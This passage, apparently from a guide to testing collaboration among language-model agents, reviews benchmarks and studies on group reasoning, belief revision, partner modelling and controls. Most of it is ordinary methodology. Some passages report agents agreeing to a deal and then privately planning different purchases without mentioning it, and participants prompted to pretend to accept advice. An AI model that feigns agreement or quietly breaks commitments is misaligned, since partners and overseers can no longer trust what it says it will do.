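These scores can be wrong. In the chat about 3, U and 8, the intervener asked whether the rule applied only to vowels or whether odd numbers also mattered. The simulated participants agreed to check all three cards, and the intervention scored 10 out of 10. But the human participants had already included the 3 before the question, and the final set still contained the unnecessary 8. Nath and colleagues nevertheless present this as a success in which the group came to include the 3. A program that compared the chosen cards before and after the question would have recorded no progress.

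### How the trained interveners did

The researchers trained six interveners from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta released in 2024. Besides DPO, IPO and FAAF, they used three methods:

- **Supervised training** imitates the better message of each pair.
- **Behaviour cloning** imitates the intervener's messages over whole conversations.
- **PPO** is a form of reinforcement learning in which a separate model scores the messages.

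For each task and condition, each intervener took part in 50 ten-turn dialogues and spoke in every turn. A separate copy of GPT-4o-mini played each participant, although Nath, Graff and Krishnaswamy (2026) name GPT-4o instead in a short conference version with the same results. In the second condition, which the researchers call the explicit modified-action condition, they told the participants to pretend to accept the intervener's advice while continuing with their own reasoning.

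The strict score for the card puzzle requires exactly the right cards. The partial score gives a quarter of a point each for turning the vowel, turning the odd number, leaving the even number and leaving the consonant. The usual wrong answer of A and 4 therefore scores 0.5, as does turning no cards at all. Each cell below gives the normal condition first, then the one in which participants were to disregard the intervener:

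| Intervener's training | Exactly right | Partial score | Change-of-mind rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAAF | 48.5% / 52.6% | 0.851 / 0.844 | 27.0% / 32.9% |
| DPO | 41.8% / 42.8% | 0.831 / 0.794 | 26.4% / 27.6% |
| PPO | 40.9% / 38.2% | 0.767 / 0.763 | 32.2% / 30.4% |
| Behaviour cloning | 36.9% / 47.4% | 0.812 / 0.809 | 26.7% / 30.2% |
| Supervised | 35.5% / 28.3% | 0.806 / 0.702 | 26.0% / 31.0% |
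| IPO | 35.2% / 39.1% | 0.825 / 0.774 | 28.8% / 27.2% |

FAAF has the highest accuracy on both scores in both conditions, although 50 groups are too few to be sure it is better than DPO. The strict percentages cannot be shares of 50 groups, since 52.6% of 50 is 26.3, which is not a whole number. They may average the final answers of individual participants, each of whom submitted a set of cards.

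The group results also cast doubt on ratings of single messages as a guide to how much an intervener helps a group. In the earlier paper, GPT-4o preferred IPO's interventions to the supervised model's 70.1% of the time, but groups did about equally well on the strict score with either intervener.

The results include no groups without an intervener, so it is unclear how much any of the interveners helped. The partial scores are 0.14 to 0.26 higher than those of the participants' initial individual answers, but discussion alone might have produced some of that gain. GPT-4o-mini also played each participant with an assigned personality and initial choice of cards, so it may have defended a wrong answer to stay in character even if it could work out the right one. Asking it to solve the puzzle alone and without a role would show whether a wrong answer reflects a wrong belief.

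### More changes of mind do not mean better answers

The change-of-mind rate is the share of participants who switch their stance between two consecutive turns. In the card puzzle, participants mark each card as "support", "oppose" or "unsure" in every turn, and a change on any card counts:

change-of-mind rate = participants who changed at least one stance ÷ all participants.

If one of four participants drops the 4 and another drops the 7, the rate is 50%, even though the first has moved towards the right answer and the second away from it. A participant who switches back and forth raises the rate with each switch.

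In the normal condition, PPO's groups changed their minds most often (32.2%) but had the lowest partial score and the smallest gain over their members' initial answers. Their strict score was in the middle of the range, so frequent changes did not reliably mean better or worse answers. When participants were told to disregard the intervener, groups changed their minds most often under FAAF, which had the best accuracy, and supervised training, which had the worst.

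A change-of-mind rate shows that a discussion is having some effect, but a tester also needs to know whether each change is toward or away from the right answer. Nath and colleagues define a suitable measure, the share of turns in which the majority's choice moves closer to the right set after an intervention, but do not report results for it.

### Why would ignoring the intervener help?

In FAAF, groups found exactly the right cards more often when their members were supposed to disregard the intervener (52.6%) than when they were free to follow it (48.5%). In the Weights Task, the groups that were supposed to disregard it also ended with more common ground, at 8.3 agreed statements compared with 5.1. These results are surprising because advice should not help more when people ignore it.

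The card puzzle results may need little explanation. The strict score rose for four of the six interveners, but the partial score fell for all six. FAAF's groups were exactly right slightly more often, but their wrong answers were worse. With so few groups, a four-point rise could also be due to chance.

The instructions were also weaker than "disregard" suggests. In the same prompt, participants were also told to consider the intervener's suggestions critically and use them if relevant. The instruction to disregard was left out on the final turn, when participants submitted their cards, so a participant could ignore the advice for nine turns and take it on the tenth. Ignoring bad advice might also improve performance. Behaviour cloning gained the most from the instruction, over ten points, as we would expect if its messages often misled the participants. Groups without an intervener would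 help to test this.

The growth in common ground in the Weights Task is harder to dismiss:

| Intervener's training | Agreed statements at the end, normal / disregard | Incorrect statements, normal / disregard |
|---|---|---|
| FAAF | 5.1 / 8.3 | 7.1% / 7.8% |
| DPO | 5.7 / 5.8 | 16.6% / 8.4% |
| Behaviour cloning | 5.2 / 4.2 | 9.4% / 6.5% |
| Supervised | 4.3 / 3.9 | 12.4% / 9.9% |
| IPO | 3.8 / 4.2 | 14.0% / 6.2% |
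| PPO | 3.8 / 5.2 | 7.0% / 13.4% |

Nath and colleagues suggest that participants who resist an intervention keep revisiting and rephrasing its claims, and so gradually settle on shared beliefs. Repetition alone should not raise the count, which includes each statement only once, but new wordings might. The same process should also have increased common ground in the card puzzle, but common ground fell there for five of the six interveners, including FAAF.

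Another explanation is that the measure counted pretence as agreement. GPT-4o read the transcript and counted as common ground whatever all the participants stated or clearly accepted. In this condition, the researchers had told the participants to "PRETEND to acknowledge and incorporate" the advice. If an intervener suggests that purple is heavier than green and three participants pretend to agree, the transcript looks the same as it would if they meant it. This could affect FAAF most if its messages contain more claims about weights. To check, a tester could count how many of the agreed statements first appeared in the intervener's messages, and ask each participant privately what it believes.

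A more basic problem with the simulated Weights Task is that it has no scale. The prompt gives only the red block's weight. Participants never receive a reading for the others and cannot deduce their weights, yet over 90% of the statements that FAAF's groups agreed on were correct. In an example from Nath and colleagues, a participant says that purple must weigh more than 20 grams but less than 50. Those are the true weights of green and yellow, the next lighter and next heavier blocks, which nobody had measured.

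The answers may have leaked from the training data. For the *Frictional Agent Alignment Framework*, the researchers gave GPT-4o the true weights when it wrote the practice conversations. The later paper uses a training set of nearly the same size (56,689 pairs versus 56,698), so it may well contain the same conversations. An intervener trained on them could have learned the weights and passed them on. Easy statements, such as that red weighs 10 grams, would also keep the error rate low. Either way, these results provide little evidence about whether groups revise their beliefs in response to evidence.

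### Repairing misunderstandings over repeated rounds

A single discussion gives a group little chance to learn from a failure. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026) therefore gave pairs of agents four rounds of a negotiation game. The agents buy resources from a shared supply for their own private projects. In each round, each agent sends up to five messages, and then both submit their purchases at the same time. If their combined requests for any resource exceed the supply, neither earns anything.

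Suppose there are six units of wood and six of stone. One agent's project needs four wood and two stone, and the other's needs two wood and four stone. Both can finish if they explain their projects to each other, but if they split everything equally, each gets three of both and neither can finish. If they agree on the right split but one buys a fifth unit of wood, they both get nothing.

The researchers varied how far the agents' interests conflict with a compatibility ratio:

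compatibility = best joint reward ÷ (first agent's best reward alone + second agent's best reward alone).

In the example, the ratio is 1 because both agents can have everything they want. If each could earn 100 points alone but together they could earn only 100, the ratio would be 0.5.

Yao and colleagues ran 720 games with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash, using only scenarios that all three models had solved alone with full information. When both agents were copies of one model and the ratio was 0.5, exchanging messages raised the pairs' earnings from 18.0% to 63.2% of the best joint reward. At a ratio of 1, it raised them from 56.8% to 87.2%.

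In games that kept the same scenario, pairs almost never repeated a set of purchases that had exceeded the supply (0.6% of the time), but they repeated workable plans that fell short of the best one 29.2% of the time. A shared history can make pairs more likely to repeat these suboptimal plans. Qwen pairs with compatible projects did so in 31 of 51 cases when both agents remembered the earlier rounds, and in 5 of 24 cases when the researchers reset one agent's memory each round.

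Yao and colleagues also report that pairs earned something in 83.3% of the rounds after a purchase that exceeded the supply, and take this as a sign that agents learn from failure. But purchases stayed within the supply in 84.3% of all rounds, so pairs did about as well after a failure as they usually did. Pairs that fail tend to be in harder scenarios, so the 83.3% may still be an improvement for them. Comparing rounds within the same scenario would show whether it is.

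Some pairs failed after apparently reaching an agreement. An agent would propose a split, get its partner's consent, and then work out a different purchase in its private notes without mentioning the deal. GPT-5 mini and Qwen did this about as often when both agents saw each other's projects at the start (13.8% of rounds) as when they did not (14.8%). Revealing the projects raised the pair's earnings from 79.6% to 85.3% of the maximum, but did not raise the share of rounds with the best possible plan.

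Yao and colleagues conclude that the remaining difficulty lies in forming and keeping joint plans, not in missing information, but their evidence is incomplete. In 12 further games, they also revealed each agent's reward function, and the share of best plans rose to 64.6%, from 50.0% with only the projects revealed, so the main experiment seems to have withheld information that the agents needed. Broken agreements are also hard to interpret when interests conflict, because an agent may have forgotten its promise or may be trying to earn more. A study of repair alone should use scenarios with a ratio of 1, where an agent can get its best result without taking anything its partner needs.

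### Choosing and updating these tasks

The card puzzle suits a developer who wants to know whether agents can talk each other out of a shared mistake, because it has an exact answer and DeliData supplies hundreds of realistic human conversations to start from. Testing one intervener took Nath and colleagues about six hours on the card puzzle and three and a half hours on the Weights Task.

The puzzle is also more than half a century old, and textbooks and websites have published the answer many times, so a current model may recite it without reasoning. Replacing A with E or 7 with 9 does not prevent this, because the answer is still the vowel and the odd number. A tester can instead change the rule to say that a card with a vowel must not have an even number, so that the cards to turn are the vowel and the even number. An agent that has memorised the famous answer will get this version wrong,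 while one that picks the cards named in the rule will get only this version right. A tester who uses both versions can tell these habits from reasoning.

The Weights Task is better for testing whether agents revise their beliefs in response to evidence, provided that the agents can weigh things. A program can store the true weights and report the result of each weighing. Using new weights for every game would prevent agents from relying on answers in their training data, and giving agents different readings would create conflicts for them to resolve. The negotiation game is more useful for testing agents that will work together repeatedly and have to keep their promises, such as assistants that book shared equipment for different teams.

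## Tasks in which the world or a teammate changes

In the card puzzle, the right answer stays the same, so an agent that revises correctly is fixing a mistake. Agents at work also hold beliefs that were right at first but became wrong when a teammate moved on to another job or a customer's account changed. Rechecking the original reasoning will not reveal the problem. The agent has to notice the change and drop the plan it based on the old belief.

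Old evidence also needs different treatment when the world can change. Suppose three independent sensors report that a pump is normal, each with a likelihood ratio of 9, and an equally reliable report an hour later indicates that it has failed. If the pump's condition could not have changed and both states were equally likely at first, the odds are 81 to 1 that it is normal (9³ ÷ 9). If a power cut in between makes the earlier reports uninformative and both states equally likely again, the odds are 9 to 1 that it has failed.

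### A kitchen with a silent partner

*Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (Goel, Ellendula et al., 2026) studies how an agent adapts to a partner in a cooking game based on Overcooked. Two cooks who cannot talk to each other fill burrito orders, which need boiled rice, grilled steak or mushrooms, a tortilla and a clean plate. A language model chooses one cook's next skill, such as putting rice in the pot, and a program carries out the individual movements. A skill lasts up to 30 steps, and an episode lasts 2,400 steps.

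The researchers use three kitchens, called Open, Ring and Forced Coordination. Forced Coordination is named after an Overcooked kitchen in which a counter separates the cooks, so each depends on what the other passes across.

The partners are 12 small programs trained by reinforcement learning. Each received different rewards for jobs such as washing plates or chopping, so it seeks out some jobs and avoids others. A partner changes jobs, for example when it leaves the sink to cook rice, but its preferences stay fixed and no switch of strategy is scripted. Goel and colleagues leave for future work the case of human partners who change strategy during an episode.

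Their agent, BayesBeliefAgent, has a separate program that estimates the partner's current job from its movements. Suppose the program gives an 80% probability to washing plates and 20% to cooking rice. The partner then picks up some rice, which it would do 2% of the time if it were washing plates and 50% of the time if it were cooking rice. The program first checks how well its current best guess, washing plates, explains the action. Because 2% is below the threshold of 4%, it registers a contradiction. It then raises the probability of cooking rice to 86%. If it updated first, its best guess would be cooking rice, which explains the action well, and it would miss the contradiction.

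A contradiction interrupts the agent's current skill only if the old guess had been stable for three updates, the guess had a probability of at least 65%, and the agent has not replanned in the last six steps. The published check multiplies the probabilities of up to ten recent actions, so ten actions that were each 70% likely would also fall below the threshold (0.7¹⁰ = 2.8%). Anyone reusing the method should adjust the threshold for the number of actions.

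### Knowing what the partner is doing and duplicating it anyway

Suppose the agent starts cooking rice while its partner washes plates. At step 8, the partner leaves the sink and fetches rice too. By step 10, the agent has correctly estimated what the partner is doing. But it chose its skill while the partner was still at the sink, and it doesn't stop until the skill finishes at step 25, so the kitchen ends up with twice as much rice as it needs and no clean plate.

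Goel and colleagues use three main measures for such cases:

- **The belief-action gap** is the share of decisions at which the agent's estimate is correct but its own skill does not complement the partner's.
- **Recovery** is the share of contradictions after which the agent chooses a complementary skill within three steps.
- **Replanning cost** is the number of times per episode that the agent interrupts a skill to plan again.

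In this example, the agent models its partner correctly but adds to the gap and fails to recover in time. If its estimate of the partner's task had stayed at "washing plates", the kitchen would look the same, but the error would be in the agent's belief and would not count towards the gap.

These are the averages across the partners, with the comparison agent's figures second:

| Kitchen | Correct estimate | Belief-action gap | Recovery within 3 steps | Both doing the same job |
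|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 79% / 78% | 20% / 41% | 66% / 39% | 15% / 30% |
| Ring | 71% / 71% | 28% / 38% | 54% / 43% | 23% / 30% |
| Forced Coordination | 61% / 60% | 42% / 47% | 31% / 26% | 37% / 41% |

The two agents are equally good at identifying what their partner is doing, but BayesBeliefAgent makes better use of that information, at least in the Open kitchen. The reason is less clear, because Goel and colleagues call the comparison agent ProAgent, an earlier planner, but in an appendix describe the same figures as those of BayesBeliefAgent without interruptions. If the comparison is with ProAgent, some of the improvement may come from BayesBeliefAgent's prompt, which, unlike ProAgent's, suggests roles that complement the partner's.

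The score for complementarity is also crude, because it comes from a fixed table that doesn't account for the state of the kitchen. In the table, the tasks that complement cooking rice are preparing the filling, handling plates and assembling burritos. Two cooks making rice for two waiting orders therefore count as a failure, and a cook who washes a fifth unneeded plate counts as a success.

BayesBeliefAgent appears to perform well with little replanning. In the Open kitchen with partners trained on plating and washing, it earned a reward of 1,533 with two interruptions per episode. Three simpler replanning rules earned 1,480 to 1,510 with 43 to 169 interruptions. One replanned every ten steps, another after certain visible events, and the third whenever a second language model triggered it.

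However, these counts leave out the planning that every agent does when a skill ends. Skills last at most 30 steps, so each agent does this at least 80 times per episode, and the saving in total model calls is much smaller than it appears from the counts. The counts are also hard to reconcile with the other results. Two interruptions can free at most 60 of the 2,400 steps (2.5%) from an outdated skill, yet the belief-action gap in this setting fell by 26 percentage points when interruptions were on. Replanning every ten steps should produce about 240 interruptions, not 43, unless the timer restarts with each skill. A tester should log every call to the planner before relying on the comparison.

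Interruptions clearly raised the reward in only two of the seven settings that Goel and colleagues analysed, both in the Open kitchen. In the Forced Coordination kitchen, BayesBeliefAgent's average rewards never exceeded 45, so the cooks completed too little work there to show much about adapting to a partner.

### Searching a house with a partner who can talk

An agent that can send messages can rely less on inferring things from its partner's movements, but it must decide what is worth saying. *Collaborative Belief Reasoning with LLMs for Efficient Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents CoBel-World, a system for making that decision, and reports tests on two existing benchmarks. In TDW-MAT, two agents search a house for objects and carry them to a destination. In C-WAH, they do chores such as preparing tea or putting away groceries. An agent's beliefs can go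 out of date when its partner searches a room or takes an object.

CoBel-World keeps a written record of each agent's beliefs. If Alice sees Bob pick up a banana, she records "Alice believes Bob holds banana". If Bob reports an apple in the bedroom, she records a nested belief, "Alice believes Bob believes apple in bedroom". Wang and colleagues call the unnested kind "zero-order" and the nested kind "first-order", though logicians usually call the unnested kind first-order.

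The difference matters if Alice later moves the apple while Bob is elsewhere. Her own belief about the apple changes, but her belief about Bob's should not. He still expects to find it in the bedroom, so she has a reason to tell him. In the published equations, however, agents update nested beliefs only from messages. If Alice watches Bob search the kitchen, she does not update her belief about what he knows about its contents.

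Before acting, each agent predicts its own next plan and its partner's. It sends a message if only one of them knows something relevant, or if their plans conflict, for example because both intend to search the same room. Otherwise it acts without talking. The two systems that Wang and colleagues compare it with have more rigid rules: CoELA writes a message before each plan, and CaPo starts a discussion of several rounds after certain events. These are the results with GPT-4o:

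| System | TDW-MAT: subtasks completed | Message tokens | C-WAH: steps needed | Message tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoBel-World | 85.1% | 901 | 52.3 | 314 |
| CoELA | 80.7% | 2,512 | 60.5 | 993 |
| CaPo | 79.4% | 4,433 | 59.9 | 11,324 |
| Two conventional planners | 75.8% | – | 68.9 | – |

The C-WAH figures are for agents that receive descriptions of objects instead of camera images. With images, CoBel-World's lead grew. It took 71.3 steps, while the other two systems each took about 99.

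Exchanging messages does not guarantee better coordination. With DeepSeek-V3.2, CoELA's agents completed 62.9% of the TDW-MAT subtasks, a smaller share than either of the two conventional planners that exchanged no messages. The token counts cover only messages. CoBel-World also has to update beliefs, predict states and plan for both agents, so it may use more computation in total even though its messages use fewer tokens.

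Removing the part that infers the partner's intentions and decides when to communicate raised the number of steps from 52 to 68. This shows that the part helps, but not whether it helps by predicting the partner or by choosing messages well. Two CoELA agents completed 63% of the TDW-MAT subtasks, a CoELA agent paired with a CoBel-World agent completed 73%, and two CoBel-World agents completed 80%, so some of the benefit remains when only one of the agents uses CoBel-World.

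Wang and colleagues also found that the language model sometimes hallucinates a belief, which then misdirects later actions. Their main scores do not measure how often this happens. Since the beliefs are written down and the simulator tracks where everything is, a tester can compare the two at every step and find which false beliefs delayed the team.

### Shared files and records that change unnoticed

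When agents program as a team, one agent can read a file, another can change it, and the first can then write code for a version that no longer exists. Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, gave teams of one to five agents 20 small programming jobs, each with its own test. Every team used copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2. The researchers either assigned the jobs in advance or let the agents divide them up themselves.

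The self-organised teams ran into three kinds of conflict. Agents edited the same file at once and silently overwrote each other's changes, replaced a file that a teammate had written earlier, or started a job before the jobs it depended on were finished. These teams had a median of 19 test failures, compared with 4 for teams with assigned jobs. These counts include failures that the team later fixed, so they are a better measure of wasted effort than of the final code's quality.

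Self-organised teams were also slower than one agent, with a median speedup of 0.88, while teams with assigned jobs reached 1.36. To judge these figures, a tester needs to know how much a team could have gained. If a share *p* of the work can happen in parallel, *n* agents can speed it up by at most

1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p* ÷ *n*).

Five agents can speed up a task by at most about 3.6 times when 90% of the work can be done in parallel, and 1.2 times when 20% can. A small speedup may therefore be due to the task rather than the team's coordination.

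Assigning jobs also had a drawback, because no agent could take over from a slow teammate. The slowest agent in each round took a median of 2.6 seconds longer than the average, compared with 1.4 seconds in self-organised teams. The study does not record what each agent believed about a file when it made an edit, so its counts cannot separate the effects of outdated beliefs from those of poor division of labour.

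*Global Coherence* (Heng, 2026) tests outdated beliefs more directly by changing records during a conversation. It uses τ²-bench Telecom, a customer-service simulation in which a customer controls a phone and an assistant controls the carrier's records. In a "stale read", a fact changes after the assistant has read it but before it acts. In a "silent revert", the assistant makes a correct change and the program later undoes it.

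Heng compared three assistants that all used the model gpt-6-sol: one without safeguards, one whose actions had to pass the carrier's current rules, and one with a version check and a monitor. The version check records the version of every fact the assistant has read and blocks an action if any of those facts has changed. The monitor sends one notice if a completed change stops being in effect.

| Result | No safeguard | Current rules | Version check and monitor |
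|---|---|---|---|
| Acted on an outdated fact | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Benchmark score in those tasks | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Left an undone change unrepaired | 15 of 15 | 14 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Benchmark score in those tasks | 0.00 | 0.07 | 1.00 |

The assistant that only had to follow current rules got a perfect score on the stale-read tasks, even though it used an outdated fact every time. The benchmark's grader does not check for outdated facts, so a tester who relied on the score would have missed the error.

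The version check prevents outdated actions by design, so a count of zero is expected. The silent-revert result is more informative because the notice did not force the assistant to act, yet the assistant redid the change in all 15 cases. This suggests that it had not noticed the revert but was willing to revise. Heng caused all these failures deliberately, so the figures do not measure how often they occur in ordinary use.

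Like the cook who keeps making rice, agents sometimes have up-to-date information but do not act on it. In another experiment, Heng gave teams a shared limit of 20 commands. Ordinary teams exceeded it in all five runs. Displaying the current total cut the median number of commands from 70 to 29, but four of five teams still exceeded the limit.

### Reports that are late, outdated or contradictory

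The robotics benchmark by Bezerra and Yamazaki tests how a model combines reports about a changing state. Each of its 350 scenarios concerns one object, such as a gauge, which is either normal or faulty. Reports arrive one at a time, each with a source, a confidence level, an observation time and an arrival time. Each report also has a "state epoch", a number that distinguishes reports about the current state from those about an earlier one.

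There are 50 scenarios for each of seven situations. In one, the model should ignore a late report that describes an earlier state but use another late report that describes the current state. In others, two reports about the same state contradict each other, or a correction replaces an earlier report. The model has to give its belief after every report, identify contradictions and cite the evidence.

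Bezerra and Yamazaki ran the benchmark on four open-weight models with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters. Each model read all the reports alone, so the results show how well models interpret pooled evidence, not how well they communicate in a group. Qwen2.5-7B was the most accurate model, choosing the correct state 83.1% of the time. A simple formula that weights reports by the reliability of their source scored 85.6%, but Qwen2.5-7B came closer to the reference probabilities. The two weakest models did worse than the formula on both measures.

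Some failures had little to do with belief, and counting them as wrong beliefs would misdiagnose the problem. Mistral-7B, for example, gave a usable answer about the right object after fewer than 1% of first reports, although most of its output was in a valid format.

Two gaps matter for anyone adapting the benchmark. Bezerra and Yamazaki say that copied reports should not count as independent confirmation, but none of the seven situations tests this rule on its own. A tester could add pairs of scenarios that contain the same two reports but differ in whether the second source has its own sensor or only relays the first report. The epoch numbers also make outdated reports easy to recognise. Removing the times barely affected accuracy in the scenarios with late reports, because the epochs were still there. A tester would have to remove the epochs and keep the times to test whether a model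 can work out that a report is outdated.

### Slow reactions and failures to revise

An agent that still acts on an old belief may be slow, may have failed to revise, or may never have received evidence of the change. To distinguish these cases, a tester should record when the world changed, when evidence of it reached the agent, when the agent's stated belief changed, and when its actions changed. In the rice example, the agent needed two steps to revise its belief and another 15 to act on the new belief. Better reasoning about the partner would save at most two steps, while a rule for interrupting the current skill could save most of the 15.

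An agent cannot be blamed for missing a change before it has evidence of it. Heng shows this with a log in which three teams repeatedly change and restore a setting, and the model has to name the current version. The model was right in all 40 tasks when it could see the last event. When Heng hid that event, three versions were equally consistent with the log, so no method could be right more than a third of the time on average. The model then got 12 to 17 of 40 right, whether it reasoned for longer or took a majority vote. When Heng added one sentence naming the current version, it got all 40 right again.

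In a follow-up that hid the last event, Claude Haiku 5.5 named the version from before that event in 76 of 80 tasks. It apparently assumed that nothing had changed, which is often sensible but was always wrong in these tasks. Testers should therefore confirm that an agent had enough evidence to know about a change before calling its behaviour a failure to revise.

A fixed deadline can also hide the difference between agents that revise slowly and agents that don't revise at all. Goel and colleagues' recovery measure treats an agent that adapts on the fourth step the same as one that never adapts. Suppose two agents each recover within three steps in 60% of cases, but by step 20 one has recovered in 95% and the other still in only 60%. The first agent is sometimes slow, while the second often fails to revise. Reporting recovery at several points shows this if the episode continues long enough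 after the change.

An agent may succeed later because it has received more evidence, so later success does not prove that it was merely slow. In three of the formats that Bezerra and Yamazaki tested with Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy fell to 20–25% after the third report and rose to 62–81% after the fourth. The third report often introduces the difficult evidence, and the fourth may resolve it. The scenarios also average only 3.3 reports, so many have no fourth report and the two figures partly describe different scenarios. Asking the model again after the third report, without new evidence, would show whether it only needed another chance to think.

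A test should measure more than how quickly an agent adapts, because an agent can also abandon a correct belief too easily. In one scenario, Qwen2.5-7B received weak evidence against a correct belief and came to favour the wrong state, giving it a probability of 53% and citing only the newest report. Tests therefore need some episodes with no real change, in which the agent should keep its plan.

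These tasks suit agents that work for a long time while other people or programs act around them. The kitchen is useful when an agent must infer what its partner is doing without messages, and the household tasks are useful when it can also ask questions or share information. For coding or customer-service agents, a tester can change a file or record while the agent does its usual work, as Heng did. This doesn't require a new simulated world. Bezerra and Yamazaki's scenarios are the easiest to run, but they can't test a team unless the tester adds a discussion between agents. If an agent will finish its job before anything can change, a hidden-profile task or a divided puzzle is a better choice.

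## Designing the test and its controls

Turning any kind of task into an experiment takes seven decisions: which ability to test, how to divide the information, who has the right to decide, which channel and turn limit to use, which partners to include, which controls to run, and how large the sample should be. It helps to make them in this order because the earlier decisions restrict the later ones.

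### Name the ability

A task brings out only the behaviour it requires. In *CPS-TaskForge*, Haduong, Wang and colleagues (2024) built a program that generates levels of a tower-defence game, in which players spend limited gold on towers to keep enemies away from their base. It comes with a checklist of ten design questions, adapted from the framework behind the OECD's 2015 assessment of collaborative problem-solving. In a trial with teams of three or four people, the players had so much gold that many layouts won, and only 4% of their messages were negotiation. To study negotiation, a tester would have to give players too little gold to buy all the towers they wanted.

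The name of the ability should therefore say what an agent has to do. "Collaboration" is too broad to build a task around, but "asking teammates for missing facts before acting" is specific enough. Here is a small invented task for that ability. A booking agent has to reserve a room for an event that needs 40 seats, step-free access and a kitchen:

| Room | 40 seats | Step-free | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
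| Ash | Yes | Yes | No |
| Beech | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cedar | No | Yes | Yes |
| Elm | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The booking agent sees only the seats column. An access agent sees which rooms are step-free, and a catering agent sees which have kitchens.

### Divide the information

Agents can hold completely separate facts, as they do here, or facts that partly overlap. Separate facts make every agent necessary and allow chance levels to be calculated exactly. Each agent can rule out one option, as in the memory-leak example, so the booking agent picks Elm a third of the time alone, half the time with one teammate's facts, and always with both teammates' facts. Overlapping facts are closer to real work and allow a decoy, but a group may then succeed without hearing from every agent.

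The tester should remove one agent's facts at a time and check that the answer becomes uncertain. HiddenBench's filters do not include this check. The tester should also vary the correct room's name and list position from game to game, in case a model favours certain names or positions.

### Decide who may decide

If every agent votes, the result shows how widely the facts have spread. If one agent decides, only that agent needs the facts, and a tester can trace a failure to what it knew. A tester can also split the authority, for example by having one agent approve the cost and another make the booking. Many organisations work this way, but splitting authority gives the group more ways to fail.

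This choice can determine whether a test finds any difference between models. Hsu and Lu (2026), in *Where Knowledge and Authority Sit Changes What an Agent Benchmark Can Resolve*, took 18 retail tasks, such as cancelling an order or exchanging an item, from the public benchmark τ-bench. They ran each task in three arrangements, with the same simulated customer and the same standard for success:

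- **Direct access:** the agent looks up and changes the shop's records itself.
- **One desk:** the agent has to go through a single service desk, which can do everything.
- **Six desks:** each desk does one job, such as handling returns. The agent knows only their names, such as Aster and Boreal, and has to find out what each one does.

These are the success rates, averaged over three runs of each task:

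| Model | Direct access | One desk | Six desks |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.2 | 89% | 76% | 13% |
| gpt-5.4 | 85% | 70% | 41% |
| gpt-5.5 | 80% | 74% | 63% |
| gpt-5.6-sol | 80% | 76% | 65% |

With direct access, the oldest model scored highest, but none of the six pairs of models showed a statistically clear difference. None did with one desk either, but five pairs did with six desks.

Hsu and Lu noticed this pattern only after seeing the data. They had planned to compare one desk with six for each model, and the drop was clear for gpt-5.2 and gpt-5.4 but uncertain for the two newer models. A later test supported a widening gap in three of the six pairs of models, all involving gpt-5.2.

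A test is useful only if it separates models by the ability it is meant to measure, but the six-desk arrangement changes many things at once. It divides both knowledge and authority, adds participants, and hides who does what. Unlike real service desks, these desks also never refer the agent to a colleague. In 72 of the 118 failures, the agent approached the right desk but never obtained something it needed. The desks are language models too, so the cause may have been a poor question from the agent or a poor answer from the desk.

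An experimenter could test knowledge and authority separately by dividing only one of them at a time. Hsu and Lu suggest another follow-up, in which the agent gets a list of what each desk does. The list might not help gpt-5.2 much, because every model already contacted the right desk for at least 62% of the required actions, but gpt-5.2 got the desk to carry out only 27% of them.

### Fix the channel and the turn limit

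Researchers can use generous limits to see what agents choose to say, and tight ones to also test whether agents can pick out what matters. If the limit is not part of the test, it should be high enough that no game reaches it. Hsu and Lu allowed 300 turns, and their longest game took 150. They also required a separate signal to end a game, so an agent could not accidentally end it with a question that still needed an answer.

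The channel can also supply a shared way of referring to things. CPS-TaskForge shows all players a coordinate grid on the map. A similar grid with labelled squares would have prevented the confusion between rows and columns in the Grok-3 maze game, but it would also have removed the need to agree on a notation.

A configurable environment makes it easier to vary these conditions one at a time. *CollabSim* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) has four tasks: a hidden profile, a trading game, an investment game, and a map task in which a guide describes a route for a partner to draw. A settings file controls how much agents can write and, in some tasks, how many take part and what they can see of each other's work.

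In the map task, GPT-5.5's route accuracy rose from 0.52 to 0.98 when the guide could watch the drawing. The set-up description includes this shared view in the baseline, but the results list it as the added condition, so anyone repeating the test should check the settings file.

Limiting messages had a less consistent effect than Chen and colleagues suggest. They report that it reduced cooperation in the investment game for all four models. But with ordinary prompts, Qwen3.6 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet did not cooperate with or without the limit, and with prompts based on collaboration theory, Qwen3.6's cooperation rate rose from 56.8% to 83.1% when messages were limited.

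### Choose the partners

Self-play needs only one model, but its results may not hold with other partners. A fixed partner makes models easier to compare because only the tested model changes, but the partner's mistakes lower every model's score, perhaps some more than others. Hsu and Lu used gpt-5.5 for the customer and all the desks. Repeating some games with a partner from another company would show whether the ranking of models depends on the choice of partner.

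A scripted partner is a program that replies according to fixed rules. It behaves the same way in every game but can handle only the requests its programmer anticipated. A prompt can also restrict how a model behaves. For example, Nath and colleagues told participants to acknowledge advice without using it. However, a model may not comply with such a prompt.

Claims about working with people require human partners, who cost much more than AI partners. At the $20 an hour that Haduong and colleagues paid, a 90-minute session with four players costs $120, or about $13 for each of its nine games. A six-desk game cost Hsu and Lu about $1.

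### Add the controls

Suppose three copies of a model play the room-booking game 100 times and book the right room in 58 games. That figure has several possible explanations, and each control tests one of them. All the results in this table are invented:

| Control | What changes | Rival explanation it tests | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All information to one agent | The booking agent sees the whole table | The task is too hard or its answer is unclear | 96% |
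| No communication | The booking agent decides alone | The agent does not need its teammates | 34% |
| Forced disclosure | The program posts everyone's facts at the start | The group cannot use the facts once it has them | 90% |
| Scripted partner | Programs answer every direct question correctly but volunteer nothing | The failures are all due to the teammates | 70% |
| Random choice | The program picks a room at random | The score is luck | 25% |

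These results would rule out all five explanations. The agent can solve the task when it has all the facts, and without its teammates it does no better than the one-in-three chance its own facts allow. With 100 games each, the gap between 96% and 90% could be due to chance, so the group seems to use the facts well when it has them.

The exact chance levels also make it possible to estimate how many facts get through. If each teammate's facts reach the booking agent with probability *q*, and it reasons correctly from what it has, then

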